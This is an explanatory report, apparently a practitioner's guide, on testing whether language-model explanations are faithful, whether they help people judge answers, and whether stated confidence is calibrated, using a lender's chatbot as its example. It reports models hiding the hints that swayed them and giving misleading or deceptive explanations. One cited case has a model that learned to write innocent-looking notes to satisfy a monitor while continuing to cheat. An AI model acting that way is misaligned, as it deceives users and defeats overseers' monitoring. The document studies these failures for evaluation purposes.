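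Some explanations failed badly, which the averages do not show. In the ten models for which the researchers give figures, 6% to 15% of explanations were what they call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again. Explanations helped least on such moral dilemmas, with an NSG of 6%, and most on predicting diabetes, with 43%.

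It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The substitute couldn't contain inside knowledge of the first model's reasons, yet it helped nearly as much. NSG was 28% to 33% with substitutes and 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations. The researchers take the consistent difference of 2 to 4 percentage points as evidence of self-knowledge, but most of the gain came from sensible reasoning about the case that another model could have supplied. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two models to predict the effects of edits, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour just as accurately as its own.

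### People as predictors

Human applicants may get less out of an explanation than a language model does. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, an NSG of about 5%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 in each condition, which could be chance. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

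The volunteers' notes suggest why. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to work out how the model would answer when asked whether few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer assumed the model would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct guess.

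When Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, the AI predictor's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The lender can use AI predictors to screen thousands of explanations cheaply, but it can't infer from the results that applicants would understand those explanations.

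### Planting a hint

An older test puts a known influence into the question and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe the 2023 experiment that made this method well known, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the position. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints that suggested an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

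Newer results are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 questions with six kinds of hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The working notes acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Models acknowledged the answer key 79% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

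These figures depend heavily on the judging method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and, for comparison, a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. The overall rate was 70% with Claude as judge and 83% with the comparison method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under Claude, with a rate of 68%, but ranked first under the comparison method, with 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly twice its rate in 2025, but Young's hints were also more explicit, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model became more candid.

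In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the models' notes mentioned the hint, but only 29% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although final answers may also omit it because they are short. Either way, a lender cannot rely on the chatbot's notes to check the answers that applicants read.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's working notes, usually called its "chain of thought", compress a huge calculation into a few sentences, so they must leave things out. In the three small models the researchers tested first, the hint test classed at least 80% of the notes as unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced some of these notes with three dots, the answer often changed,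 in up to 60% of cases for one model and kind of hint. In those cases, the model had evidently been using the notes even though they omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models answer repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting or hidden data, which suggests that limited space was not the only reason for those omissions. Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between incomplete and invented explanations matters to a developer, who would fix the two differently, but less to an applicant, who reads only one reply.

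### How a false explanation can still predict

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning isn't enough to explain its output. A language model does many calculations at once and can reach the same answer by several routes, but the written reasoning describes only one. Models also correct errors without mentioning it. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

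Mayne and colleagues answer that explanations shouldn't be discarded, because they do help to predict behaviour. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation can help someone predict what a system usually does without helping them decide what to do. Suppose that people who are new in their jobs tend to have low incomes and so ask to borrow too much relative to what they earn. Someone who believes the chatbot's reason will then predict many of the lender's other refusals correctly, because short employment often accompanies the real cause. But an applicant who waits until she has two years in her job will still be refused if nothing else has changed.

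Barez and colleagues also recommend using stated reasoning to communicate with models and monitor them, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation without further checks. The remaining disagreement is about how far the favourable results extend, and each test covers a narrow range of cases. Mayne and colleagues studied yes-or-no judgements, mostly about rows from a table. The hint experiments involve one obvious influence that the researchers chose. Karvonen and colleagues looked at odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, but only where an edit to the prompt could isolate a cause. In those cases, explanations by models without special training didn't help predictors. A loan decision resembles the cases Mayne and colleagues studied, whereas a long conversation about someone's debts is closer to those Karvonen and colleagues studied. Good results on loan decisions therefore wouldn't justify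 trusting the chatbot's explanations in the debt conversation.

### Making explanations more faithful

Developers can train a model to give more faithful explanations, but so far the improvement is mostly limited to cases similar to those used in training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for writing notes that helped a second model predict their answers to altered questions. With planted hints, this raised the second model's score for detecting a hint's influence by 35 points. With more general changes to the questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for it. The training teaches a model to disclose that it followed a hint, such as a professor's opinion, but doesn't teach it to ignore the hint.

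Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and rewarded a model for mentioning them only if they had changed its decision. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides that Jordan wants to be helpful. If "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", the model may decide that Jordan wants to take the credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. The correlation between the words that mattered and the words the explanations mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it stayed high on new sets of questions. But the improvement from training on random words carried over only weakly to cases where users stated their opinions in one of the two models, and not at all in the other. Cheah and colleagues also found that a model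 could learn to detect which words had changed its decisions without mentioning them in its explanations.

Training models to explain themselves can even do harm. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on investigators' explanations of the models' behaviour. The models' explanations then helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Barez and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for notes that satisfied a monitor, and the model learned to write innocent-looking notes while continuing to cheat. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training, so that a good result on them remains informative. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that a standard goal of training should be for models' descriptions of themselves to match their behaviour.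 They hope that a model that can accurately describe its failures could also help correct them.

A lender that buys its chatbot can usually change only the instructions, and it still needs to test the explanations that result. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts, such as film reviews, and then edit each text just enough to reverse their own classification. An edit was faithful if it reversed the classification. One version of the instructions told the model to first list the words that had led to its classification. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on film reviews, this made the explanations look more like human reasoning but made them less faithful. The share of edits that fell on words people considered important rose from 43% to 60%, while the share that reversed the classification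 fell from 92% to 82%.

Kalyvas and colleagues didn't ask readers how convincing they found the edits, so overlap with human choices is only a stand-in for plausibility. Faithfulness dropped mainly in the larger Qwen models, and some other models improved on both measures. Still, a lender that judged new instructions by how sensible the replies looked would have chosen the less faithful version for that Qwen model.

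### A checklist for testing explanations

1. Name the system that the explanation is about, and test the version that customers use, with the same instructions.
2. Draw a random sample of real explanations. If 100 of them pass, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.
3. For each explanation, write down what should happen to the output if the reason is true, before running anything.
4. Change the stated reason to a realistic value and rerun the system, about 30 times if its output varies.
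5. Change what the explanation omits, including instructions and the order of the facts, then change facts in pairs.
6. Have people predict the system's output in new cases with and without the explanation, and record their confidence as well as their accuracy.
7. Check the text that users see, not only the notes behind it.
8. Repeat the tests whenever someone changes the scoring model, the chatbot or its instructions.

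| Sign of a failed check | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| The output barely moves when the stated reason changes, alone or together with other facts. | Stop giving that reason. |
| Changing something that the explanation omits moves the output a lot. | Add the missing factor, or remove its influence if it shouldn't count. |
| The chatbot gives different reasons each time for the same decision. | Take the reasons from the scoring model and present them in fixed sentences. |
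| People become more confident but predict no better. | Rewrite the explanation around a criterion that they can apply, then test it again. |
| Two automatic judges disagree about which explanations are faithful. | Rerun the system on the disputed cases. |
| New instructions make replies more convincing, but more of them fail the counterfactual test. | Go back to the old instructions. |

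## Testing whether explanations help people judge outputs

A faithful explanation may still not help people judge whether an answer is right. When the lender's chatbot tells a refused applicant what would have got her approved, the lender wants her to believe the answer if it is right and doubt it if it is wrong. If an explanation makes applicants more likely to believe right and wrong answers alike, it has only made the chatbot more persuasive. Researchers test for this by comparing how many right answers and how many wrong answers people accept with and without the explanation.

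### Explanations that only persuade

Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people used an AI's help to decide whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw only its recommendation and confidence.

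As Masters and colleagues' talkative route assistant showed, an explanation may not need useful content to persuade people. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), 30 people used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose it. Four of ten chose it when the app described its calorie calculations and level of certainty, and so did four of ten when the app's only explanation was that salad would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

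Thirty people are too few to settle the question, and other experiments suggest the opposite. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. Eiband and colleagues suggest including a group that sees an empty explanation, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one.

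### Working notes and one-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues compared the kinds of explanation that chatbots commonly give. They divided people into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers to engineering entrance exam problems, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full working notes, a summary of them, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

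For each group, the paper gives the share of right answers that people accepted (recall) and the share of accepted answers that were right (precision). Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. For people who saw only the answers, this share was 60.9% × 46.7% ÷ 53.3%, or 53%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
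|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Working notes | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the notes | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The paper also states these rates directly, with differences of less than 1.5 points.

Palod and colleagues conclude that working notes and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but people who saw working notes were just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Palod and colleagues also describe explanations as increasing false trust, but in their own figures false trust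 was highest among people who saw no explanation.

The sample is too small to settle most of this. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. Even if the judgements were all independent, the 6-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with working notes is just larger than its margin of 13. So the experiment gives some evidence that explanations help people accept right answers, but it doesn't show whether they change how often people accept wrong ones.

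People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. They rated the working notes as helpful in 57% of cases. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the notes helpful and 36% when they found them unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found the notes unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%).

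### Arguments for and against

An earlier experiment shows more clearly that two-sided explanations can make people less accurate when a one-sided explanation would have been right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people judge deliberately hard-to-check claims, with 16 people in each group. When ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict, people who read it were right 87% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read arguments for both sides. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, the figures were 35% and 56%.

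Two-sided explanations therefore raised the share of correct judgements by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the AI was right, compared with one-sided ones. They improve accuracy overall only if the AI is wrong more than 14 ÷ (14 + 21), or 40%, of the time. The same calculation on Palod and colleagues' figures gives 39%. Both experiments are small, so the match may be luck, but it suggests that an experiment in which half the answers are wrong makes two-sided explanations look better than they would with a more accurate system. By Si and colleagues' figures, if the lender's chatbot were right 80% of the time, people would judge 77% of its answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 70% with two-sided ones.

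In that comparison, both mistakes count as equally bad. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, two-sided explanations are still better if believing a wrong answer does more than 2.7 times as much harm as doubting a right one. The refused applicant's 16-month wait is surely more than 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary phone call. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, believing a wrong answer would have to do about 13 times as much harm for two-sided explanations to be better.

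The design of Si and colleagues' experiment may also have caused part of the loss. People who read the one-sided explanation saw ChatGPT's verdict, while those who read both sides had to reach their own. Many chose the side with the better argument, which fails when the model invents facts. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third when arguing for the claim and said he ranked fifth when arguing against it, so a reader who doesn't follow baseball couldn't tell which was true.

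### Sources and evidence

Readers can use sources to check an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The figures below show how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

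| Shown with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong on their own. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links were real and relevant, unlike the random ones that Ding and colleagues tested.

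Contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time and with the consistent ones 83% of the time.

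More people look at evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims. The AI had got half of them wrong. Two documents that the AI had used were one click away in the same window. Both documents were opened for every claim by 64% of participants, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported using this evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen.

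In that experiment, people followed the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time when they also read an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% when they read neither. These differences could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations needn't cause overreliance when people have the evidence. That may be right, but the 4-point increase with verdict explanations is close to the 5-point increase Kim and colleagues found, so the two experiments don't really conflict. Explanations also made people read less. People opened all the documents 83% of the time with no explanation, compared with about 56% in the other two groups.

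Reading evidence takes longer than reading an explanation. Si and colleagues' participants spent 2.5 minutes on each claim with Wikipedia passages and 1 minute with ChatGPT's explanation, and were about equally accurate overall. When the explanation was wrong, participants who saw only the passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 43% for those who saw both, though that difference could be due to chance. Giving people less to read can save some of the time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers against a few retrieved passages worked faster than people with the whole document and did about as well. People who used a language model's explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

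For a loan refusal, the best evidence is a second run of the scoring model. The chatbot could show the applicant, side by side, that her application for $12,000 has a risk of 31% and the same application for $8,000 has a risk of 19%, instead of giving her a link.

### Why the results conflict

In one recent experiment, a language model's explanations helped people judge its answers, as intended. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong.

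| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| An expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. But each group had only 20 students, and the second column depends on four questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for that column as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is that explanations helped students recover from the AI's mistakes.

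The share of wrong answers doesn't explain why this result differs from the others. It was 40% here and 50% in the experiments by Palod, Kim and Warren and their colleagues.

The studies' results may differ partly because of how they were scored. Palod and colleagues' participants only had to decide whether an answer was right. Cohen and colleagues' students had to replace a wrong answer with the correct one, so an explanation that helped them solve the question would raise their score even if it didn't expose the AI's mistake. Warren and colleagues had people choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Choosing more research carried no penalty, and a person who always chose it would never have followed a wrong verdict.

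Whether an explanation helps also depends on what readers already know. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem, those who saw no explanation correctly judged 80% of the AI's answers, compared with 62% for those who read two-sided arguments. Among participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time, the figures were 47% and 64%. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that the same explanation can distract an experienced loan officer and help a new one.

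But knowledge doesn't protect people from every bad explanation. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a screen on which an AI ranked job applicants. Each manager then saw the screen again with one of three additions: the features that had affected the ranking, what would have changed it, or the model's general criteria. Both times, they answered five factual questions about what the screen showed.

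Managers gave fewer correct answers with the general criteria than with the plain screen, whatever their self-reported knowledge of AI. The number fell from 2.7 to 2.2 among those with little or moderate knowledge and from 2.5 to 2.0 among those with a lot. Yet the managers' average rating of the screen's clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness rose from 2.9 to 3.1 out of 5. Everyone saw the plain screen first, and no group saw it twice, so fatigue may explain part of the fall. But managers who saw the important features didn't do significantly worse on their second screen, and those with a lot of knowledge improved from 2.0 to 3.4, though that group started unusually low, which probably exaggerates the gain.

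The best-supported reason for the conflict is that readers could check the explanations in some studies but not in others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't check a physics derivation. Contradictions helped Kim and colleagues' participants because the participants could spot them without outside knowledge. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found something similar with news headlines. Among 589 people, deceptive AI explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, but they had less effect when their logic was invalid.

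Cohen and colleagues also tested 100 students on visual puzzles that asked them to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Everything the students needed was on the screen, but explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't make them significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, students with these explanations found the right panel only 16% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it is hard to match a written description to a pattern of shapes. The two experiments also used different models, so the quality of the explanations may matter too.

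### Measuring whether readers can catch errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability: how well an answer's justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the justification. Then they measure how often readers judge correctly with the justification in each group, and take the plain average:

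v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A score of 1 means readers always judge correctly. Someone who believes every answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, no matter how accurate the model is.

Zhu and colleagues used this measure on seven models, with other language models as the readers. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on human preferences had a similar effect. Before this training, one small model's justifications for its answers to school maths problems helped readers catch 72% of the wrong answers they had missed without them. After the training, the figure was 60%. None of these models is current, but the results suggest that upgrading a chatbot may make its remaining mistakes more convincing.

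Adding new information to a justification helped, but making it simpler or more formal, or adding expressions of doubt, didn't reliably help. In maths, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare its answer with several other attempts at the same problem and point out disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

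The evidence from people is limited. Nineteen students judging answers to competition maths problems were right 84% of the time without the justifications and 81% with them. The AI readers agreed with the students only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Like AI predictors, AI readers are useful only for a first screening.

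### Making people decide first

Another approach, "cognitive forcing", requires people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. A loan officer, for example, would estimate an applicant's risk before seeing the system's estimate of 31%. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that such methods reduce overreliance but don't improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also reject more correct answers.

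One reason may be that people who commit to an answer first hold on to it even when the AI is right, as another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments suggests. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37% alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after the explanation, though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, the students who had been least sure of their own answer switched 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had been most sure.

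This method could suit loan officers, who have some basis for an estimate, but a refused applicant has almost none because she has never seen how the lender scores anyone.

### A test plan

The lender has a five-part plan to test a new reply that tells refused applicants what would have got them approved and shows them the two runs of the scoring model side by side.

The test compares four groups that all see the same answers, such as "You would have been approved for $8,000." The first group gets only the answer. The second also gets an empty explanation: "We worked this out from the details in your application." The third gets the chatbot's current explanation, and the fourth gets the new one.

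**Planted errors.** Each person judges eight answers about invented applicants, four right and four wrong. The software draws them at random from a pool of 40 right and 40 wrong answers, so that a few unusual questions don't determine the result. The wrong answers should be real mistakes the chatbot has made, with the explanations that would have accompanied them. If there are too few, the lender can ask the chatbot to argue for a wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues did. The side-by-side display also needs realistic errors, such as a second run that used an outdated income.

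People earn 25 cents for each correct judgement and pay 5 cents each time they reject an answer. The charge represents the trouble of phoning the lender. Without it, they could reject every answer without penalty, just as participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment could do more research without penalty.

**Sample size.** Suppose people accept 55% of wrong answers without an explanation, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of judgements of wrong answers needed in each group is

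n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 388.

The lender needs more than 388 judgements in each group, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the lender has to multiply 388 by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6. That gives 621 judgements, or 156 people, in each group and 624 people in all. A small pilot would show whether 0.2 is realistic. To detect a change of 5 points instead of 10, the lender would need about four times as many people. With 25 people in each group, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, it could reliably detect only changes of about 25 points or more.

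**A rule for dropping an explanation.** The lender writes the rule down before it collects any data, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards. It drops an explanation in either of these cases:

- People accept wrong answers at least 5 points more often than they do with no explanation.
- The gap between right and wrong answers accepted is less than 10 points wider than with the empty explanation.

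With 156 people in each group, an explanation that has no effect on how often people accept wrong answers would fail the first condition by chance about 8% of the time. An explanation that raises acceptance by 10 points would pass it about as often. The second condition requires a change roughly large enough to be unlikely by chance alone.

The results might look like this:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
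|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 55% | 7 points |
| Empty explanation | 70% | 63% | 7 points |
| Current explanation | 76% | 66% | 10 points |
| Two runs side by side | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

The current explanation fails on both counts. It leads people to accept more right answers, but the empty explanation produces over half of that increase. The lender should replace the current explanation with the side-by-side display, even if applicants rate the current one as the most helpful.

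## Telling users how sure the system is and where it fails

In the lender's test, applicants accepted half of the wrong answers even with the best explanation. The lender can give them another reason for doubt by showing how likely each answer is to be wrong as they read it.

| Signal | What an applicant might read | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "I'm 75% sure we would have approved $8,000." | A confidence figure for each answer, checked against real results |
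| Phrase | "I'm not sure, but we might have approved $8,000." | The same figure, and evidence of how applicants read the phrase |
| Warning on an unfamiliar input | "We have seen few applications like yours." | A measure of how closely the application resembles the training data |
| Refusal | "I can't work that out. Please call a loan officer." | A rule for which questions to refuse, and someone who can answer them |
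| Standing notice | "This assistant can make mistakes." | Nothing |

### Getting a confidence figure and checking it

A developer with access to a model's calculations can read the probability it assigned to an answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did. A developer without that access can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer, or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

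Asking is cheap and works with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right when it does so. The lender therefore has to check the figure. It collects a few hundred of the chatbot's answers, has loan officers find out which were right, and groups them by stated confidence. The results might look like this:

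| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 120 | 72 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 50% | 0 points |

An applicant who reads "90% sure" expects one such answer in ten to be wrong, but one in four is wrong. With 200 answers, the measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap. With only 20 answers, the margin would be 19 points, and the lender couldn't tell whether the display was wrong.

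A common correction, temperature scaling, uses the formula that turned the scoring model's total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A confidence of 90% corresponds to s = 2.20. Dividing s by 2 gives 1.10, or 75%. The same division turns 70% into 60% and leaves 50% unchanged, so it corrects the whole table. Real results never fit this neatly, and the lender should choose the divisor on one set of answers and check it on another.

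A corrected figure can still mislead particular groups. Suppose half of the 200 answers marked 90% went to salaried applicants and half to self-employed applicants. Of each group's 100 answers, 90 were right for salaried applicants and 60 for self-employed applicants. The original 90% was accurate for salaried applicants, but the corrected 75% is 15 points too low for them and still 15 points too high for the self-employed.

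### How well current models state their confidence

Models from 2025 and early 2026 differ widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives an average of 0.1875.

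Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%. The Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Still, the larger model beat the smaller one within each generation, which matters to a lender considering a cheaper, smaller model for its chatbot.

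On much harder questions, a stronger model was badly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved geometry problems that it rated at least 50% likely to solve, give a probability for each, and then try them. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved 9.

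| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because a model that picks only problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated. Predicting success on a problem also differs from judging a finished answer. But the model did better on the problems it rated higher. It solved 24% of those it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7% of the others. Even if its chatbot's percentages are too inaccurate to show to applicants, the lender might still use them to decide which answers a loan officer should check first.

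Even accurate percentages may not help applicants, since seeing the model's probabilities didn't help Cohen and colleagues' students with law school questions.

### Phrases such as "I'm not sure"

The wording of a system's confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. In the experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants could use a model's answer or look up the answer themselves. They used 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They used 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", although a writer might treat these two phrases as synonyms. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, but a gap of 32 points is large even for a sample that small.

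*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people vary substantially in how much doubt they see in the same phrase, so wording that is right on average will mislead some readers.

According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models hedge often, but their hedges don't reliably match their own certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favored helpful, decisive-sounding answers over expressions of doubt. In one study it covers, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was serious or the user sounded anxious. An applicant who writes that she is desperate for the loan may therefore get less warning than one who asks calmly.

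Extra training can improve how a model hedges. On one set of factual questions, a model trained for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* conveyed its confidence better in words than other models did in percentages. A lender that can't retrain its chatbot could have its software add a fixed phrase whenever the corrected confidence figure falls below a set level.

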